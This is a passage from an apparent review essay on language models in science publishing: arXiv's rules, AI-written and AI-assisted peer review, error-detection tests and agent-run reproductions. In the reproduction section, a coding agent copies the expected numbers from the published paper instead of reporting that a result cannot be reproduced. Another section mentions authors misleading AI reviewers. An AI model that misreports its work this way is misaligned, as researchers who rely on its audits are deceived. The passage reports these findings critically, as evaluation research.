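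Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomes arXiv's ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). She says research has plenty of rules and few ways to enforce them, and she considers paper mills the main target. Reese Richardson, who measured the growth of paper mills, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. Thousands of manuscripts a year contain hallucinated references, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. He argues that if they pursue only a few, authors will have little reason to worry.

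Richardson may be too pessimistic about deterring honest but hurried authors. Checking 50 references takes about an hour. If an author would give up 100 hours of work to avoid a year's ban, a 1 percent chance of being banned makes the check worthwhile. arXiv may be able to reach that rate, because it uses detection software and takes complaints from readers. Paper mills are harder to deter because the ban falls on the customer, and the mill can sell its next paper to someone with a clean record.

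The ban also does nothing about volume. An author who uses software to check the references and delete the chatbot's remarks can keep posting thin papers without breaking this rule. Sigurðsson adds that tools for catching AI text soon become outdated because AI systems change and authors adapt, and that testing and deploying new ones takes a lot of work.

### Fewer kinds of paper, fewer kinds of author

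arXiv has also narrowed what it accepts. Since 31 October 2025, according to Singh (2025), anyone posting a review article or a position paper in computer science has needed proof that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted it. Position papers argue for an opinion. The Decoder reports arXiv's explanation. Such papers used to be rare and good, but LLMs have made them easy to mass-produce, and many of the new ones were little more than an "annotated bibliography".

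Surveys are a sensible target for the rule because an LLM can write a passable one without running an experiment, and the *Lancet* audit found more fabricated references in reviews than in other papers. But the rule moves work to journals as well as reducing it. A survey that an arXiv moderator might have rejected in ten minutes now goes to a journal, where two or three reviewers may spend hours on it. If journals are more overloaded than arXiv, then arXiv has solved its own problem partly by adding to a larger one. Requiring banned authors to pass peer review first has the same effect.

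A January 2026 rule requires new authors to get an endorsement from someone who already posts on arXiv before they can post there, Gault reports. Previously, a university email address was enough. Endorsers risk their reputations when they vouch for strangers, so they should keep out many fake authors, but they may also keep out real ones they have never met.

### What newcomers lose

Early-career and independent researchers have the most to lose from new barriers because they have less money and fewer contacts, but the cap barely restricts most of them. It allows 24 papers a year, about ten times the average of 2.38 that Kusumegi and colleagues found for arXiv authors in 2022, an average that includes papers submitted by someone else. A doctoral student who finishes three thesis chapters in the same month has to wait a few weeks to post the third. Rejected papers count toward the cap, which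 is harder on people still learning what moderators want, but they can submit again the next month.

The endorsement rule is a greater burden, at least the first time an author needs an endorsement. A student whose supervisor uses arXiv can get one in a day, but a student at a small college where nobody uses it has to write to strangers, who have good reasons to ignore requests from people they don't know. The rule on surveys and position papers also hurts people without a track record, since a journal may take months to decide on an argument that is timely only now.

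The ban treats everyone alike, but it could be harshest on junior researchers, because a student about to apply for jobs can't withstand it as a professor usually can. arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be on the paper, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier. A student could be banned for a year because a senior colleague pasted in references that don't exist. For collaborations of thousands, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration, which identifies the person at fault. It would be fairer to offer small teams something similar when the evidence shows who did what.

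Doing nothing also hurts newcomers. Good papers wait behind bad ones, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may come to rely more on authors' reputations. A cap on submissions that protects moderators' time without charging authors seems a reasonable trade-off for an unknown author. Submission fees look like the worst option, unless journals waive them for people who can't pay.

### Rewarding fewer papers

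None of these rules weakens the reasons for submitting. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that the community could lower *v* by giving less credit for publishing in selective journals. Nobody can do that alone, because *v* depends on what every hiring panel and funder thinks. They also warn that publication rewards give researchers a reason to work hard and take scientific risks. They write that it "remains far from clear" whether science would be better off with smaller rewards.

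The more popular proposal is to stop counting papers and judge each candidate on her best two or three. Gross and Bergstrom favour it, as does Pierce at *Organization Science*. It would remove the reward for another mediocre paper, so researchers would probably write fewer. But it might raise *v* instead of lowering it, because a paper in a famous journal matters more when a panel looks at only three papers than when it sees a list of 30.

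In the LLM example, suppose the reform halves the number of papers written, from 200 to 100, and doubles the relative reward for getting into the selective journal, from 5 to 10. Submissions to that journal would rise from 62 to 74. Every paper it doesn't publish goes to a less selective journal for review, so reviewers across the field would handle 154 submissions instead of 242. Most reviewers would be better off, but editors of famous journals would complain more. To prevent the rise in submissions to selective journals, panels would have to read the papers and ignore where they appeared.

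If 200 people apply for a post and each sends three papers, a panel that spends an hour on each paper needs 600 hours. Reading only the papers of ten shortlisted applicants takes 30 hours, but the panel then has to choose the shortlist some other way, and the easiest is to count publications.

The evidence that researchers respond when their papers are counted is stronger than the evidence that they change when the counting stops. Some business schools, for example, published much more in the journals that the Texas ranking counted, though the ranking may not be the only reason. Ending the counting could have less effect than starting it did, because researchers who have spent years learning to write many papers will still know how, and they will expect their next employer to count papers.

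Some organisations have begun to treat very high output as a warning. Clarivate left 432 authors out of one edition of its list of Highly Cited Researchers, which universities like to advertise, over "extreme levels of publication relative to field baselines", according to Times Higher Education's *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* This removes one reward for publishing an implausible number of papers. But a researcher who uses an LLM to go from three papers a year to six would not be excluded, and would still benefit from a longer publication list.

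Large funders are better placed than single universities to go further, because they can apply one rule to every applicant in a country. They could also test the rule by allowing only three papers per application in randomly chosen competitions, then comparing how much those applicants and applicants in other competitions publish over the next few years.

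## Language models as peer reviewers

Peer review can use LLMs in three ways. Some reviewers let a chatbot write the report and submit it as their own. Others get automated comments on their draft report and decide what to change. Conferences and journals can also commission AI reviews, label them, and give them to editors alongside the human ones. Editors can discount a labelled AI review, but they may mistake an undisclosed one for an expert's independent opinion.

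Most of the evidence comes from AI conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. Their workload has grown quickly. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026.

### Reviews that reviewers didn't write

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) analyses the roughly 76,000 reviews written for ICLR 2026. Emi wrote it for Pangram, which sells the detector he used. The detector sorts reviews into five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 10.6 percent of reviewers used LLMs at ICLR 2024. The methods differ, so the two figures can't show exactly how fast the practice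 grew. Reviewers for journals such as *Organization Science* have also used LLMs.

Emi tested the software on reviews from ICLR 2022, which were written before ChatGPT's release. The software labelled none as fully AI-generated and only about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. So it rarely mistakes human prose for AI prose, but the test didn't include reviews that an LLM had rewritten from the reviewer's own notes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which five detectors often labelled such reviews as LLM-written. Some of the 21 percent therefore probably express a reviewer's own judgement, reworded by an LLM.

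Reviews that contained more AI text gave papers higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers are letting LLMs, which tend to overpraise, judge papers for them. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) cites an earlier study of ICLR 2024, which also linked LLM-assisted reviews to changes in scores and acceptance rates. But reviewers who use chatbots may be more lenient anyway, or know less about the subject. A randomised trial can separate these explanations from an effect of the chatbot itself.

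### What a ban changed at ICML

ICML ran such a trial in 2026. Its permissive policy let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors accepted this policy for 16,877 papers, and the organisers randomly moved 1,686 of those papers to reviewers who could not use LLMs at all.

The ban made almost no difference. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, rated them slightly better, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved this advantage. A second comparison looked at 940 papers, each assessed by reviewers randomly assigned to each policy. It found no difference in rated quality and a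 difference of 0.002 in scores.

Many reviewers ignored the ban, which makes the result harder to interpret. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classified 48 percent of sampled reviews under the ban as human-written and 35 percent under the permissive policy. If the ban affected scores only by changing those 13 percent of reviews, the margin of error is wide enough that LLM use could raise or lower a review's score by about half a point.

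An anonymous survey suggests a much wider gap in use, with 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban saying they had used an LLM, compared with 91.5 percent under the permissive policy. On those figures, the average effect of using an LLM could be no more than about a tenth of a point. The true gap may be somewhere between the two estimates, because Pangram can't detect a reviewer who only asks a chatbot to explain a theorem, and reviewers who broke the ban may not admit it. The trial is good evidence that limited help does little harm, but it didn't test having an LLM do the whole review.

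### Automated feedback on draft reviews

Thakkar and colleagues built a tool that comments on a reviewer's draft review without adding criticisms of the paper. It looks for vague complaints, rude remarks and questions that the paper already answers. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the tool pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

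In an experiment at ICLR 2025, about half of 44,831 reviews were randomly selected to receive feedback from a language model. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4 percent of those in the control group. The feedback therefore prompted revisions to about one in six of the reviews that received it. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time.

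That comparison covered only reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions. It also didn't include revisions by the control group, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewers taking a second look at their reviews. Acceptance rates were 32.3 percent for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Authors and reviewers wrote about 6 percent more to each other afterwards. The tool cost about 50 cents per review and made some reviews clearer, but there is no sign that it improved decisions.

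### An official AI review for every paper

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference, one of the largest in AI, gave all 22,977 papers in full review a review labelled as AI-generated, as well as at least two human ones. The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps. It could run code and search the literature, and it criticised its own draft before producing a final version. It gave no score or recommendation. The AI reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar a paper.

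Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 survey responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points better than human ones at finding technical errors and 0.48 points better for thoroughness. But they considered the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22. They called the AI reviews useful in about 54 percent of responses and disagreed in 20 percent.

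The survey was voluntary, and authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did. Authors may resent a human reviewer who gave their paper a low score, whereas the AI gave none. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether decisions improved. Reviewers and chairs reported in only 14 percent of their responses that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

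Biswas and colleagues also had an LLM plant 783 flaws in published papers. The AAAI system found 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for a single prompt. It found 76 percent of the correctness errors but only 45 percent of the flaws in how a paper presented its significance. The test didn't measure false alarms or include human reviewers, who may miss more. In an older experiment that Kim, Deng and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw.

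### How AI and human criticisms compare

In the most detailed comparison, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

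| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

A higher share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were useful, but the best human reviewers made more useful criticisms in total. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make as many as they liked. The scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 by GPT-5.2. An author would therefore learn more from the best human review, though she would also have to read more minor points.

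About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no match in any human review, and 82 percent of those were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers would have repeated only 46 percent of the human reviewers' criticisms. All 82 papers had already passed peer review, so the study can't show how well AI recognises papers that journals should reject.

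These scientists considered the AI's criticisms more significant than the human ones, while people at AAAI complained that the AI nitpicked. The limit of five criticisms may explain the difference, since it forced the AI to choose. LLMs also seem to be worse at recognising significant papers than at spotting significant flaws. In written comments, AAAI participants complained most often that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human assessors tended to select the proposals that people considered novel, but GPT-4o did not.

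AI reviewers may also favour prestigious institutions, because they learn from text by people who defer to famous names. Little research has measured how strong this bias is in peer review. Removing authors' names should reduce it, though an AI that can search the web might still identify them. Authors can also mislead AI reviewers into giving weak or even fabricated work a high score.

### Authors who write for the reviewer

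If AI reviews become common, authors may start designing research to get favorable ones. Liu and colleagues model this as a game. Each author does either exploratory research or research designed mainly to get accepted. Each reviewer either checks papers carefully or relies on proxies, which are signs of merit that take little effort to check. People and machines can do either, and more people adopt whichever approach is currently more rewarding.

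In their illustrative case, acceptance is worth 1. A paper designed for acceptance costs 0.1 to produce and an exploratory one 0.2. With the acceptance rates they assume, authors can expect these payoffs:

| | If all reviews are careful | If all reviews rely on proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for acceptance | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

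Let *x* be the share of authors who design for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that rely on proxies. The payoff from designing for acceptance exceeds the payoff from exploring by −0.1 + 0.4*y*, so authors abandon exploration once *y* passes a quarter. Reviewers gain −0.2 + 0.4*x* by using proxies, so they stop checking carefully once *x* passes a half. Their gain rises with *x* because authors who design for acceptance add to the reviewing workload. The community ends up either with exploration and careful review or with neither, depending on where it starts and which group adapts faster.

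Authors get 65 percent of their papers accepted in both outcomes, so publication counts look the same. But Liu and colleagues assume that a paper designed for acceptance is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one, so scientific value falls by 40 percent. Reversing the decline takes a large intervention. Guaranteeing careful, separately funded assessment for more than 75 percent of papers is enough, and so is giving careful reviewers a bonus above 0.2. A temporary bonus can also work if it lasts until enough people have changed their habits.

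The 40 percent loss is an assumption, and if papers designed for acceptance were worth 1.2, the same shift would benefit science. The result about volume is more informative. If authors who design for acceptance can write two papers in the time an exploratory paper takes, they get 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, against 0.45 for the exploratory paper, even when every reviewer is careful. In that case, better reviewing alone can't protect exploratory work.

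The loop works only if extra work pushes reviewers to rely on proxies for quality, and if relying on proxies favours papers designed for acceptance. An AI that checked claims carefully and cheaply would make overworked reviewers less likely to rely on proxies. The ICML trial found no change in average scores, but that doesn't settle whether proxies favour papers designed for acceptance, because higher scores for conventional papers could have offset lower scores for unusual ones. A better test would compare how each kind of paper fares with and without AI in the reviewing.

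### The case that human review can't keep up

Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fighting Fire with Fire* that journals need to allow AI. Submissions to *Management Science*, which published their article, rose 22 percent between 2024 and 2025. In their model, the time an author waits is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of papers reviewers can handle in a month and λ is the number that arrive. If a journal can handle 100 papers a month and submissions rise from 80 to 95, an increase of 19 percent, the wait becomes four times as long. The journal can shorten the wait by having reviewers spend less time on each paper, but this makes reviews less accurate.

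Bhargava and colleagues also argue that many reviewers already use AI in private. If several consult similar chatbots, they may repeat the same mistake, and the editor will think that independent experts agree. Bhargava and colleagues propose that the journal run its own AI review first. Authors could reply to it or withdraw their paper, and human reviewers would then see the paper, the AI's comments and the reply. The AI would not recommend acceptance or rejection.

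Their numerical example assumes an AI less accurate than a single hurried reviewer. Reviewers give the AI's assessment a weight *w* of 20 percent in their own. The variance of the editor's error in judging a paper is

*w*²/*q* + (1 − *w*)²/(*nr*),

where *q* is the AI's precision (0.5), *n* the number of reviewers and *r* each reviewer's precision. With the same total reviewing time, *r* is 0.7 for three reviewers and 0.84 for two. The first and third rows below are their results, and the other two follow from the same formula.

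| Reviewers | Error variance (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 0.476 |
| Two people, no AI | 0.598 |
| Two people with AI | 0.463 |
| Three people with AI | 0.385 |

Two reviewers with AI do slightly better than three without it. Bhargava and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra time each remaining reviewer gets, but by their own formula the journal would do much better to keep the third. The gain from using two also disappears if reviewers give the AI less than about 15 percent of the weight or more than about 31 percent, and a tired reviewer could easily rely on it more than that. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, suggests it may be better to show the AI's report to only one reviewer, so that the other investigates independently.

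Human review sets a low standard of reliability for AI to match. The NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Overloaded reviewers probably disagree more often. All three models in the *Nature* study produced a larger share of useful criticisms than the worst human did, so an AI review could well be more useful than a report from the weakest reviewer an editor can find. But an editor who replaces several reviewers with AI to avoid their mistakes also loses the variety among them.

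A journal's need for help also depends on which papers it receives. Editors can reject obviously derivative work quickly, so when it surges, their workload grows less than the number of submissions. Plausible papers with hidden flaws take reviewers much more time, and AI's skill at finding technical errors would help most with those.

### What reviewers may do now

Most large computer science conferences either ban reviewers from using LLMs or allow only limited use, according to Kim, Deng and colleagues. ICML let authors insist on a ban, and they did so for 29 percent of papers. Only 16 percent of reviewers preferred the ban, and half had no preference. Even reviewers who were allowed to use LLMs had to choose a service that doesn't train on the manuscript and limits how long it keeps the data.

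ICML enforced the ban with a hidden mark in each PDF that could reveal when a reviewer had given the file to an LLM. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers to the conference broke the rules. The mark flagged about 1.5 percent of reviews under the ban, far below the 22.5 percent of reviewers who admitted using an LLM. Rejection was a severe penalty for the few reviewers caught, and it also affected any co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

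ICLR lets reviewers use LLMs if they disclose it, but holds them responsible for any resulting false claims or invented references (ICLR, 2025). Its organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs then judged the quality of those reviews, and ICLR says it will drop reviewers who repeatedly write poor ones. Having chairs judge the reviews takes more of their time than an automatic penalty would, but it protects reviewers who used an LLM only to improve their English.

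Several journals and publishers restrict AI in peer review, partly because a public chatbot may store a confidential manuscript. Some are also testing official uses. The medical journal *NEJM AI* is trying AI reviewers in a "Fast Track" process. The physics publisher IOP Publishing has a tool that compares reviews with one another. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in Peer Review* reports that the tool checked about 500,000 reviews from 2020 to 2025 and found 89 exact duplicates and nearly 2,500 that overlapped with another review by at least 60 percent.

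## Using language models to make research more rigorous

AI reviews reach editors after a paper is finished, but an author who runs similar checks on her own draft can still rerun an experiment or drop a claim. The hope that LLMs will lead to better papers rests largely on such checks, because in Duede and colleagues' model, papers become more thorough when LLMs speed up optional work. How much the checks help depends on how many real errors the LLM finds and how many false alarms it raises, since a person has to investigate every warning.

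### Criticism before submission

Google offered authors its Paper Assistant Tool, or PAT, before they submitted papers to ICML or to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It reviewed more than 4,700 papers. The tool divides a manuscript into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and returns one report of suspected errors and suggested improvements. Only the authors see the report, and they decide what to act on. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, give the results of a survey:

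| | STOC, 124 responses | ICML, 733 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback was very or mostly helpful | 93% | 91% |
| Feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |
| PAT found a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
| Authors ran new experiments because of it | | 31% |

One STOC author, Vijay Vazirani, said PAT found "a subtle though fatal bug in my algorithm", which he fixed in time. Google surveyed users of its own tool, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer. But if each response concerned a different paper, respondents alone reported substantial gaps in about 270 papers, or 6 percent of the papers PAT reviewed.

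The second row of the table is less encouraging, as more than a third of respondents did not consider the feedback mostly factual. Some authors also complained that PAT had rejected valid proofs. Running a model repeatedly finds more errors but also produces more false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten problems per run, with a one-in-ten chance that the list includes a critical error. After ten runs, the author has to check about 100 warnings to find, on average, one critical error.

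*PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks a draft along with its code and data. It looks up the references, compares the text with the code, works through derivations, and can rerun experiments if the author approves the cost. For each criticism, it identifies a particular sentence, equation or line of code and suggests a fix. Twenty-five graduate student authors tried it on 30 unfinished papers and judged each of its 1,299 criticisms separately, about 43 per paper. They agreed that 70.6 percent identified a real problem, and rejected or were unsure about the rest, about 13 per paper. More experienced researchers might have judged some of them differently.

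Authors who get a long list of criticisms from an LLM also need good judgement, their own or a supervisor's, to tell which ones matter. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, compared an LLM's criticisms of ICLR submissions with those that human reviewers later made. In a test on ten papers, the LLM anticipated 79 percent of the reviewers' points when it repeatedly discarded duplicates and added new criticisms. Cutting the list down was harder. The best possible choice of 32 criticisms from a pool of 256 would have covered 79 percent of the reviewers' concerns, weighted by seriousness, but selection methods that relied only on the paper covered 40 to 44 percent.

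### Finding errors in finished papers

Researchers measure how many errors LLMs miss by giving them papers with known mistakes. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 91 real errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. In May 2025 the best model found 21 percent of them, and only about 6 percent of its warnings were correct.

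Other researchers plant the mistakes themselves. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) adds 100 mistakes to ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important passages. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) adds 357 to 30 preprints, including a changed decimal place and percentages that add up to more than 100. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tests models on research into the effects of government policies.

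| Test | Errors | Highest share found |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors, several fields | 21% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors, mathematics and computer science | 90% |
| Litvak | 100 planted errors, psychology | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted errors, astrophysics | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted errors, machine learning | 81% |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | One error per paper, policy evaluation | 99% |

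The first two rows aren't directly comparable, because Jayaram and colleagues used only the errors in equations and proofs from Son and colleagues' collection and graded the answers less strictly. But models have improved over time. On Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test, the best models found about 30 percent of errors in early 2025 and 99 percent in July 2026. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, written for the Russian science magazine N + 1, that LLMs also beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching 99 percent. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott add that models find a smaller share of errors when a paper contains more than one, and that the models' stated confidence is a poor guide to when a person should check.

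An author's choice of model greatly affects how many errors are found. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 61 percent of the errors in astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 percent. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37 percent. Claude found 79 percent of the numerical errors by reading alone, and 91 percent when it could also write and run code to check for them.

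Models have the most trouble noticing what a paper leaves out. Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, he had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reviewer would ask about the omission, because the authors could have tested many outcomes and reported only the ones that worked.

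The best single system in that test found 71 errors, so it is worth using several models, especially since the best one costs about 30 cents a paper. Having models vote on which warnings are right is less promising. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges shared so many mistakes that their votes gave only about as much information as two independent ones.

### False alarms

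In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to review 2,500 published AI papers. One model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and another screened its findings for false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes potentially serious, including a dataset size overstated a hundredfold. The checker also missed many mistakes, finding only 60 percent of the 90 that the researchers planted in their own papers.

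Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10 percent for most of their 12 systems. Mathematical warnings were the main source of false alarms. The team counted only clear-cut warnings, and LLMs did much of the judging.

These rates are low enough for an author checking her own draft, but someone who publicly accuses other people of errors needs a much lower one. In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, checked a few of the claims about papers he knew and concluded that the first "error" on the list wasn't one. He found that the paper's claim that simulations matched observations was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it. Durrett says that many of the 872 are the AI's own mistakes, though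 he and Torrey checked too few to estimate a rate.

Durrett's complaint is compatible with Bianchi and colleagues' 83 percent figure if small mistakes are common and major ones are rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 papers contain a major error, and that a checker flags 90 percent of those papers and 10 percent of the rest. It will correctly flag four or five papers and wrongly flag nine or ten, so about two-thirds of the flagged papers will have no major error.

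A bare verdict that a paper contains errors is even less informative. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one mistake in 99 percent of papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 reported "clear errors" in almost every article, and that the number of such reports depended far more on which model was used than on the journal.

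False alarms are less of a problem when an expert checks a few papers in his own field. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all of them. For example, ChatGPT flagged an error in a proof in his own 2023 paper, in a section he had long had doubts about.

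Researchers can also have an LLM write an ordinary program to do the checking. Mathias Christmann, a chemist in Berlin, used AI to write a script that examined more than 3,000 papers from the journal *Organic Letters*. Only 40 percent had error-free mass measurements, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025). A molecule's formula determines its mass, so a script can recalculate the expected value. The script gives the same answer every time, and although it may contain a bug, a chemist can test it on known compounds before using it on papers.

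### Reproducing published results

Reproducing a result means getting the same numbers from the same data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two coding agents could reproduce 221 results from 54 papers, given each paper's data and code. The researchers had already run the code, so they knew the right answers. Claude Code got 93 percent of the results right, and got every result right for 78 percent of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62 and 36 percent, partly because it often couldn't get the code to run. The researchers chose only papers with working code, so these rates measure the agents' ability, not how reproducible social science is.

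In ten of the tasks, data or code was missing and the correct answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Both agents recognised this every time when they had only the authors' files. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code was right only 63 percent of the time, because it tended to copy the expected numbers from the paper. Codex was right 90 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 60 percent when the researchers asked for analyses that closely matched the published results. An auditor should therefore hide the published results from the agent.

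*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the data from 48 papers and a description of the methods, but hid the results and the original code. For the three best agents, 85 to 91 percent of the estimates they produced had the same sign as the original. Guessing that every effect was positive would have been right 68 percent of the time.

An AI attributed many of the mismatches to the paper omitting something an outsider needed, such as which number in the data stood for Democrats. People audited 49 of these diagnoses and confirmed only 33, with another ten uncertain. Having an agent attempt a reproduction is still a useful test for an author to run before submitting, because if the agent can't rebuild her results from her methods section, another researcher may not be able to either. A mismatch can also expose a misprint. In *Do AI Coding Agents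 Homogenize Research?* (2026), every reproduction disagreed with one entry in a published table, because the table gave two stars for statistical significance to a result that should have had one.

A failed reproduction usually doesn't mean the authors made a mistake. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers before a conference published them. Each paper's authors first filled in a checklist explaining what their code should reproduce and what might prevent it, such as private data. Only 17 of the 85 failed checks required action from the authors, as did three of the 48 successful ones. Human reviewers raised 20 issues, and the authors resolved them all with new code, extra material or explanations, though some results were still only partly reproduced.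 Auditors also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues describe a project at ICML 2026 whose organisers withdrew an accusation after discovering they had compared running times in different units.

Rerunning faulty code produces the same faulty number, so reproduction alone can't reveal a flawed analysis. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites a comparison in which AI-led teams were substantially worse at spotting errors in code and data than teams with more human involvement. Good records make such errors easier to trace. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes an experiment in which AI agents linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them.

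### Testing other reasonable analyses

A result can be reproducible and still depend on one debatable choice, such as which outliers to remove. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and counts how many support the conclusion. This was impractical for most teams before AI agents. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) divides the work among several agents. One lists the possible choices. Another rules out invalid ones and fixes the statistical test before anyone sees a result. A third runs the remaining analyses, and a fourth checks the code. The process takes hours and costs tens of dollars per paper.

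Gao and Xiao applied it to ten studies from a management journal and ran 1,755 analyses. The agents reproduced the original estimates in every paper. Most of the alternative analyses pointed in the same direction as the published result, but many weren't statistically significant. For two of the papers, no valid analysis gave a significant result in the published direction. In five papers, the authors had claimed their findings were robust in ways that their own data didn't support.

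These papers aren't necessarily wrong, because AI agents decided which analyses were valid and could have misjudged. In three cases they rejected the authors' main choice, which the authors might be able to defend. Gao and Xiao keep the papers anonymous, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right, and no one has measured how often the agents raise false alarms.

Authors could also misuse such a system by running 200 analyses for a few dollars and publishing only the one that gives the result they want, much as the teams behind template studies do. To prevent this, authors can choose their analyses in advance and publish every result.

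### Searching the literature

To search the literature, an author gives the model a claim, gets back papers that support, contradict or anticipate it, and opens them to verify the answer. Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether systems could detect when a real paper doesn't support the claim that cites it, which is harder than spotting invented references. On astrophysics papers, their own system, which has to retrieve and read the cited work, caught 47 percent of planted citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27 percent. On machine learning papers, three systems that didn't have to retrieve anything caught 58 to 60 percent, apparently because the models already knew that literature better.

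Even the best system therefore missed about 40 percent of the citation errors, so an author still has to read her sources when a report finds no errors. Such a report also doesn't prove that her idea is new. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a test of ten systems that were better at recognising copied or paraphrased claims than at recognising ideas spread across several earlier papers.

### Publishing null results

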